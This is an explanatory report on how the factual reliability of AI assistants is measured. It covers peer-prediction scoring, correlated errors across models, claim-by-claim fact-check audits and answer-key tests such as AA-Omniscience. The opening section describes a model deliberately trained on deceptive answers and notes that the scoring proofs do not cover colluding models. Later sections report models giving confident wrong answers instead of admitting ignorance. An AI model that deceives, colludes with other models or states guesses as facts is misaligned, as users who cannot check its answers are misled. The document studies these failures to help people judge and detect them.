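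*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A separate "expert" model estimates how probable one model's answer is, then estimates it again after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the rise in log probability. The researchers repeat this for every pair of models and every expert, and add up the scores. Because only the rise counts, a model gains nothing by always saying yes, since an expert that expects that answer learns nothing from seeing it. The researchers prove that, if all the models start from the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups whose members' beliefs differ. Neither result covers models that collude.

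In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy on 37,079 questions in 85 fields. The expert was a tiny model, far weaker than the one it was scoring, but this worked better than having a much larger model judge the answers directly.

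This is good evidence that the scores can separate honest answers from deliberate lies. But only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, so an honest answer usually matched others. If most of the models made the same sincere mistake, it would predict their answers well and so score well.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Everything so far depends on how independent the errors of real models are. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option.

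| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but models with no known connection could also err alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those.

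Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for whether the same company made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. When two strong models are both wrong, a user is therefore less likely to find out by comparing them. Strong models don't necessarily share more mistakes in total, because they make fewer.

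Mistakes in answer keys could explain some of this, because they alone could make strong models look more alike in their errors. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong. Two excellent models will both answer those questions correctly, and the test will record shared errors. If each model has 8% of its answers marked wrong, more than a third of its supposed mistakes could come from the key. For weak models with 40% marked wrong, the effect is small.

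*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether mistakes in the answer key explained the errors that models shared on questions asking for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, and removing them hardly changed the shared errors. However, the models were small, and one would expect key errors to matter least for small models. The paper also found that the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern), compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from one model. Asking a second model is therefore a better check than asking the first one again.

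More recent models still seem to make the same mistakes as one another. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone.

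Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models missed. One depended on a document the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid. The researchers also report that models of similar ability are more alike than models from the same company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they measured similarity by overall agreement, and two models that are usually right will agree often even if their errors have nothing in common.

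*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. This comparison needs some caution because the human figures come from other work, and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models make more similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Leaderboard results suggest the opposite pattern, but this comparison has only two strong models, and deviating on a task is not the same as getting a fact wrong. Ding (2026), in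 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but reports this only for the two smaller of the three Claude models tested. Stronger models probably do make more similar errors on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but it is still unclear whether they do in general.

### What shared errors do to a panel

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that k models with an average error correlation of r carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. The study used nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.4, and no number of models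 would be equivalent to more than 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that when errors are equally correlated, adding models eventually stops reducing the error rate.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72%, and when the models were split, the majority was right only about 63% of the time, so unanimity was very informative. Kohli stresses that unanimous answers still fell short of the 99.99% accuracy expected from independent voters of the same quality. The study marked answers against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

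Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. In practice, 67 models from 21 providers all failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share the correlations predicted. Chen suggests that, much as in the broken example above, every model gets the same small group of questions wrong.

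The format of a question also affects how often models are wrong together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model was wrong on 10 of them. The second result is more relevant because people usually ask assistants questions without options. However, the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a user who compared them would see that at least one was wrong.

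### What asking a second assistant is worth

These measurements allow a rough calculation. Suppose two equally accurate assistants answer a question with four options, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the rate found on Helm. A reasonable guess for the correlation between their errors is 0.4, since Kohli found 0.39, and Chen found 0.38 and 0.46 between assistants from different companies on two sets of tests.

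| Accuracy of each assistant alone | Accuracy when they agree, if errors were independent | Accuracy when they agree, with correlated errors | Chance that the first is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 43% |
| 60% | 87% | 75% | 37% |

Asking a second assistant is clearly worth the minute it takes. On questions that assistants usually get right, an answer's chance of being wrong falls from 10% to about 3% if a second assistant agrees with it. Someone who assumed that the assistants' errors were independent would estimate 0.4%, roughly an eighth of the real risk. On harder questions, one in four of the answers that the two assistants agree on is wrong, and the user may not know which kind of question she has asked.

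With an open question such as a date, wrong guesses can scatter over many years, which makes agreement more convincing, though less so if one wrong date is popular. Web search could make agreement more or less convincing, since it may correct a misconception both models learned in training or lead both to the same bad page. Manrique and colleagues tested their models without internet access, so their figures don't show which effect is larger.

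The second assistant's accuracy matters more than which company made it. Choosing one from a different company helps only a little. In Chen's tests, the average error correlation on easier questions was 0.53 for assistants from the same company and 0.46 for assistants from different companies. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

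Disagreement is often the more useful result, because it means that at least one assistant is wrong. In the first row of the table, it lowers the user's confidence in the original answer from 90% to 43%. It doesn't show which answer is right, and in about 15% of those disagreements both are wrong. Asking more assistants and taking the majority answer is a poor way to decide, since the best single model beat the majority vote of 15 on Colombian law. If the user knows that one assistant does better on similar questions, she should lean towards its answer, and if the matter is important she should look for a source.

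## Claim-by-claim audits and the claims they cannot settle

When two assistants disagree, one way to settle the matter is to look it up. Researchers do this for whole answers, using programs that split an answer into single claims and check each one against reference works or search results. The method works without an answer key, but it depends on evidence, which is often scarce on obscure subjects.

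### Split, retrieve, judge

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern that later audits follow. A language model first splits an answer into "atomic facts", short claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1987" contains at least two: that the home is in Kingston and that it became a museum in 1987. The program then retrieves passages from a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the passages support each claim. The score is the percentage of claims that are supported, so an answer with 14 supported claims out of 20 scores 70%.

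*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this score: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. The Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987 for the Marley museum violates the third, so a judge could find support in it for either year.

The score also ignores what an answer leaves out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five ways of training models to be more factual. The model with the highest score on biographies wrote about three words per person. Another model, which had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, gave general facts about garden designers instead. Nearly all of these facts had support, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1.

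Two well-known successors appeared in 2024. SAFE, by Jerry Wei and colleagues, searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims so they make sense on their own, and discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore, by Yixiao Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that evidence could in principle confirm, so it leaves out opinions and advice.

Every step of an audit can go wrong. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. A small hand check in *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, found missing claims in about 29% of cases and wrong verdicts on 8.5% of claims. In three-quarters of the wrong verdicts, the system had marked an unsupported claim as supported. The choice of checker can matter even more. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, one checker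 found no support for 28.8% of 2,000 claims, and another found no support for 11.0%. Both checkers rated finance worst, so comparisons between subjects may be more trustworthy than the percentages.

### Silence and contradiction

FActScore labels each claim either supported or not supported. "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Suppose two assistants each make 100 claims, and Wikipedia supports 70 from each. It contradicts the first assistant's other 30 claims and contains nothing about the second assistant's other 30. Both score 70%, although everything the second assistant wrote may be true.

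With only two verdicts, the score depends heavily on how much the evidence covers. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, scores fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. On more technical material, failed searches can lead a checker to reject most of the true claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on research reports written by AI. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims and VeriScore only 37.0%, often because they defaulted to "unsupported" when a search found nothing useful.

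A third verdict separates claims that the evidence does not address from claims that it contradicts. VeriScore has one, but its final score merges the two groups again. Saeed and Razniewski report all three verdicts separately in the LLMpedia project discussed earlier. Their judge's instructions give the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris, the verdict must be "insufficient", their term for unverifiable.

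Not every checker has adopted the third verdict, and *EAVer* (2026) still has only two. In *ElementCheck* (2026), the third verdict, "not enough evidence," also covers claims that some search results support and others contradict, so a disputed date gets the same verdict as one that no page mentions.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia began with a single article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. A model wrote it without searching, marked terms that might deserve their own articles, and then wrote those articles in turn. gpt-5-mini produced about a million articles this way. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, produced about 120,000 each, and smaller runs on chosen topics brought the total to about 1.3 million. The three models' subjects soon diverged, and only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections.

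Saeed and Razniewski audited a random sample of 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's articles. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged them against two tiers of evidence. The first was the subject's Wikipedia article, if one existed. The second was up to three pages from other sites, chosen with the help of a scored list of 133 sites that included encyclopedias, government agencies, academic publishers and news organisations.

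| Evidence | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all 1,000 subjects | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Other sites, all 1,000 subjects | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Other sites, the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The headline figure of 68.4% therefore leaves out 433 of the 1,000 subjects. For 122 of those, the second tier had nothing usable either. If every claim about these 122 is counted as unverifiable and each article is weighted equally, the whole sample averages about 57% supported, 1% refuted and 42% unverifiable.

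The program searched for evidence using only the subject's name. This keeps an article from influencing which evidence the judge checks it against, but it also means that the program didn't search for particular claims. "Unverifiable" here means that one to three general pages about the subject didn't settle the claim.

One human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the supported ones, 81.8% of the refuted ones and 93.9% of the unverifiable ones. The figures for refutations are inconsistent, because agreeing with 81.8% of 33 means the annotator judged at least 27 claims refuted, while the paper puts that total at 24. A larger problem is that 33 supported verdicts are too few to check a refuted share as small as 1.2%. If Wikipedia contradicted one in 33 of the claims the judge marked as supported, the true refuted share would be over 3%.

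A companion paper that Saeed and Razniewski published in September 2026 shows how the verdicts change with distance from the starting article, Vannevar Bush. Wikipedia supported 94.0% of the claims one link away, 80.3% three links away and 56.0% six links away. The refuted share never exceeded 2.0%, while the unverifiable share rose from 4.0% to 43.0%. The group one link away contained only ten articles, but the decline continues through the larger groups.

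### How many of the claims are true

Even if the judge's verdicts are right, the share of true claims in the Wikipedia sample could be anywhere from 68.4% to 98.9%. A common way to get a single figure is to drop the unverifiable claims and calculate the share of the rest that are supported. That gives 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or 98.3%. (The paper's own figure is 97.1% because it is the average of the ratios for each article.) Dropping the unverifiable claims assumes that they are true as often as the others.

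| Share of unverifiable claims that are true | True claims, one link from the start | True claims, random sample | True claims, six links from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 68.4% | 56.0% |
| Half | 96.0% | 83.7% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

The assumption hardly matters near the start, where only 4% of claims are unverifiable, but six links away it determines almost the whole answer. About 97% of unverifiable claims would have to be true for the model to be as accurate six links away as it is one link away, if such claims are equally likely to be true at both distances.

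### Whether obscure subjects bring more falsehoods

Saeed and Razniewski think the model is about as accurate far from the start as near it. In the first paper, they write that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth" and that the evaluation fails to cover what the model knows. They repeat this in the main text of the companion paper but are more cautious in its abstract. The unverifiable claims could be "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination", and the evidence doesn't show which.

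The claims that Wikipedia does settle suggest that the model makes more errors about obscure subjects. Wikipedia contradicts 1.3% of these claims two or three links from the start and 3.5% six links away. Both shares are small, which gives the confident reading some support, and the second comes from only 102 articles, but it is nearly three times the first. The refuted share of all claims stays near 1% partly because Wikipedia settles fewer claims six links away.

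Saeed and Razniewski can also cite a separate test on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles. Plenty of evidence exists on these subjects to contradict a false claim, yet Wikipedia refuted only 0.8% of gpt-5-mini's claims about them. But the model should be most accurate on these subjects, so the result doesn't show how accurate it is on obscure ones.

To refute a claim, an auditor needs a source that contradicts it. An article that gives the Marley museum's opening date is enough to refute a wrong date. But if an assistant invented a winter closure for repairs, the auditor would probably find no article that contradicts it, because reference works seldom list things that didn't happen. So false claims are harder to settle than true ones, and probably even harder when the article on the subject is only a few sentences long.

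The refuted share could be much lower than the share of false claims, because it equals that share multiplied by the chance that the evidence contradicts a false claim. Six links from the start, the refuted share is 1.0%. This result is equally consistent with 2% of the claims being false if the evidence contradicts half of all false claims, 10% if it contradicts one in ten, and 40% if it contradicts one in forty.

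Comparing the models gives some reason to doubt that nearly all unverifiable claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski audited 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, so the evidence was the same for each. The paper's averages imply that about 10% of gpt-5-mini's claims were unverifiable and a little over 1% refuted, compared with about 17% and 4% for Llama. If gaps in Wikipedia were the only cause of unverifiable claims, Llama shouldn't have so many more of them. Some of the extra claims are probably errors, although Llama's claims may also have involved more obscure details.

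Another clue comes from a trial that Saeed and Razniewski ran to choose their settings. With the settings later used for the full encyclopedia, Wikipedia supported 89.5% of the claims in 500 articles, refuted 4.5% and left only 6.0% unverifiable. The refuted share was almost four times the 1.2% in the main audit, as one would expect if better coverage exposes more errors. But the trial used different articles, and coverage can't be the whole explanation. In the main audit, articles two links from the start also had good coverage, with 14.4% of claims unverifiable, yet Wikipedia refuted only 1.1%. When gpt-5-mini reasoned for longer before writing, the refuted share in the trial rose to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski put down to extra speculative detail. The refuted share can therefore change with the articles and settings, even for the same model.

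The companion paper also warns that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist. An invented person has no article in any reference work, and no page would contradict the claims about him, so the refuted share is best read as a rough minimum for the share of false claims. It also can't show whether false claims are more common for obscure subjects. That requires tests on obscure facts with known answers.

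### Looking again at unverifiable claims

A second search settles some of these claims. Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper gives the example of gpt-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research conference. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left the other six unsettled. Evidence from the second search supported five of those six. This is a single page that the researchers chose to demonstrate their website, and a well-known conference is easier to look up than most of the encyclopedia's subjects.

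Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore more systematically. Two of them checked 300 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, they found support for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35% of the claims it had rejected.

Fact-checking systems sometimes leave a claim undecided even when they have the evidence to settle it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims that people had already labelled. The final verdict was "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model declined to decide, and in the other 18 automatic rules overturned its definite verdict. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence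 stating that the holiday honours them and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, such rules lowered the system's accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%. The evidence was so often available because the system searched only small collections of passages that annotators had selected in advance. When it searched the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

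Older models also often declined to decide. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated, and GPT-4o wouldn't classify 43% of them.

Some claims remain unverifiable even with better searching. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They searched separately for each claim, and three professional annotators read the results, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. If any annotator found evidence for or against a claim, that overrode a colleague's "not enough information". The annotators had at least one page to inspect for all but two of the claims, yet 29.2% of the claims still ended up unverifiable.

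That unverifiable share is close to LLMpedia's 30.5%, but Niwa and colleagues' annotators refuted 13.1% of the claims, about eleven times LLMpedia's share. Some of that gap reflects harder material, since the questions came from rumours, and the models were also different. Searching for each claim separately probably helped to find contradictions too. Whatever the cause of the gap, a reader who knows that about 30% of an assistant's claims are unverifiable can infer very little about how many are false.

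An audit in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) also left some claims unsettled. Its system could verify nearly 70% of 1,337 claims in machine-written news, and did worst on rare claims with little evidence.

### When experts supply the labels

All these checks have used human judgment as the standard, and it can be poor on difficult material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each student had published in the report's field and had written the question it answered. The researchers knew the answers for 143 of the claims, having inserted an error into 120 and confirmed that the other 23 had support. The students knew that there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

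The students judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims had support, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were planted errors they accepted.

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims and give its verdict with evidence, after which the student decided whether to revise the original label. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after two more with stronger agents. In the first round, students who had been wrong usually switched to the right answer when the agent was right. When both had been wrong, which happened on 11.2% of the claims, no student corrected the mistake. A second look therefore seems to have helped only when the agent provided better evidence.

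This improves the labels but leaves them open to revision. Huang and colleagues publish the reasoning behind each verdict so that others can challenge it, and the work took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims. They also found older collections with labels that had become outdated as new evidence appeared. One collection listed as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind that label had found no increase, but later research with longer follow-up reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

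## Tests with answer keys, by subject and on obscure facts

Unlike an audit, which starts from whatever an assistant wrote and then looks for evidence, a test with an answer key starts from established facts, so nearly every answer gets a definite mark. Researchers can then compare results across assistants, across subjects, and between famous and obscure facts. Those results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

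SimpleQA, which Oumi used on Google's AI Overviews, is a well-known test of this kind. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had one person write each question with its answer and a second person answer it independently, and kept only questions where the two answers matched. They also favoured questions that OpenAI's own models got wrong, so GPT-4o, one of the company's best models at the time, scored only 38%. They estimated that about 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, so an assistant that scores 97% may know everything the test asks.

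### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional knowledge released in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the name of the Arkansas county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case.

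GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or too similar to others. The models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to admit when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer."

Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with each grade, in that order, the three scores are:

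Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate therefore covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know.

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability q of being right gains 2q − 1 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score whenever q is above one half. That threshold is low for someone who can't check the answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

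### The results at launch

Only three of the 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, had a net score above zero at launch. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues reported the accuracy and hallucination rates below, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Chance that an answer was wrong |
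|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

(The last column leaves out partially correct answers.)

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four and gave the fewest wrong answers per 100 questions. But when it did give an answer, that answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than one from GPT-5. Haiku got so few questions right that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones.

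Other models soon did better. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached a net score of 13, mainly because it was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4.

### The standing in December 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguities and errors. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Models scored an average of two points lower on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the improvement since 2025 doesn't come from easier questions.

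Claude Fable 5.2 leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12% of Fable's responses were wrong. Of the 21% of responses that were not fully correct, roughly 57% were wrong answers (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). When Fable gives a definite answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time.

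Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score isn't among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%. At that accuracy, it would give one or two wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Fable's 12.

People who can easily check a model's answers should look at accuracy first. A programmer who can run the code loses a minute on a wrong answer, but has nothing to try if the model declines to answer. The hallucination rate should carry more weight for people who can't check, particularly on obscure subjects, where the model knows less. The table shows what would happen if a model's hallucination rate stayed the same while its accuracy fell, assuming no partially correct answers.

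| Accuracy on the subject | Chance that an answer is wrong, at a 57% hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong, at a 4% hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 36% | 4% |
| 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 5% | 92% | 43% |

LFM3-1.7B, in the bottom row, is a very small model with the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. Small models tend to know few of the answers, so a model like this could guess rarely and still get most of its answers wrong. A user who can't check the answers therefore needs the accuracy figure as well as the hallucination rate. With both, she can calculate how often a model is wrong when it answers.

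### Whether a better model is a more reliable one

General rankings, which many people use to choose an assistant, were a poor guide to factual reliability when AA-Omniscience launched. Jackson and colleagues compared models' net scores on it with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index and badly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, outscored Kimi K2 Thinking on AA-Omniscience despite being less capable in general. Larger models were more accurate, but they weren't consistently less likely to hallucinate.

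Fable 5.2 now leads both rankings. It is first of 74 models on the general index, with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In October, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led both.

Part of this agreement is built in, because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the general index (10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating). In October Opus led GPT-6 Astra by only one point on the general index, which a ten-point advantage in AA-Omniscience accuracy would be enough to produce. The overlap doesn't explain Fable's high score, though. AA-Omniscience contributes about 10 of its 65 points, but recalculating the index from the other eight tests alone would give it almost the same score.

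General ability is probably a decent guide to how many factual questions a model can answer correctly, but a much worse guide to how it responds when it can't. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis's figures, put GLM-5.2 within four points of GPT-5.5 on the general index, but reported hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 94%, so it almost never declined to answer the questions it couldn't get right.

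Even how much a model knows doesn't closely follow how well it reasons. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. A user who had seen only the reasoning scores would have had no reason to prefer Opus for factual questions.

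### Differences between subjects

Different models led in different domains when AA-Omniscience appeared. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Less capable models also did relatively well in some domains. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

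For current models, Artificial Analysis charts results by domain, coloured from red for the lowest score in each domain to green for the highest. Because each domain has its own scale, a model can be green in both law and health while getting far more law questions wrong. The chart is useful for choosing a model for legal questions, but not for deciding whether to trust AI more on law than on health.

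Version 1.1 also has fewer questions for comparing subjects. If its 3,000 questions were spread evenly, each domain would have 500 and each of the 42 topics about 71. For a model that is 79% accurate, the margin of error would be around four percentage points in a domain and nearly ten in a topic. The margin for a topic's hallucination rate would be about 25 points, because that rate depends only on the questions the model didn't get right, of which there would be about 15. A user with a question about taxation can learn something from the domain score, but differences between good models on a single topic are mostly noise.

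Accuracy can differ just as much within a subject. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from six regional BBC services, each in its own language. Accuracy was 79% for BBC Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst on Hindi.

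The chatbots understood Hindi well enough, but they often found English-language pages that gave different details. One question drew on a BBC Hindi article that gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. The chatbots instead answered from English sources that put it at 10–12%. The test counts whatever the article reported as correct, so the BBC's figure isn't necessarily the better one. BBC Hindi also covers more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language, but this explains only part of the gap.

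### Facts that few people have written about

The evidence that models do worse on obscure subjects goes back to 2023, when Alex Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts such as a person's occupation. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better than smaller ones mostly on popular subjects. Even the largest model tested, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered fewer than a fifth of the questions about the least popular subjects. Giving the models retrieved text helped most with unpopular subjects.

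Page views only indirectly measure how much of a model's training data covers a topic. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) measured this directly by counting the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell. Harder wording is therefore unlikely to be the only reason models do worse on obscure questions.

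Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to do well on the rarest facts through size alone. Models have become much better at recalling specialised facts without anything like that growth. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% at launch and is now 79% on a somewhat harder set of questions. Since 2023, developers have also changed things other than size, including the training data and how long a model reasons before it answers.

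This doesn't show that the gap between famous and obscure facts has closed. AA-Omniscience doesn't sort its questions by how much people have written about each topic, and a fact that only experts know may appear in hundreds of textbooks. The 2026 audit of gpt-5-mini's encyclopedia found signs that the model makes more errors about obscure subjects.

Web search changes which facts count as obscure. With search on, the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested depended on search engines finding a fact, and no longer on how often it appeared in their training data. Their failures to find anything relevant clustered around very local details, such as incidents in villages and statements by people the English-language press had barely covered. Finding no relevant page, or finding one with different details, accounted for 71.5% of all errors. BBC reports are fairly easy to find online, so chatbots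 would probably make more errors on questions about harder-to-find sources, such as parish newsletters.

### Why rare facts produce errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts, such as people's birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

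Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not give that person's birthday. So if someone asks about a birthday chosen in the same way as the original 1,000, there is roughly a 20% chance that the training text does not include it. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

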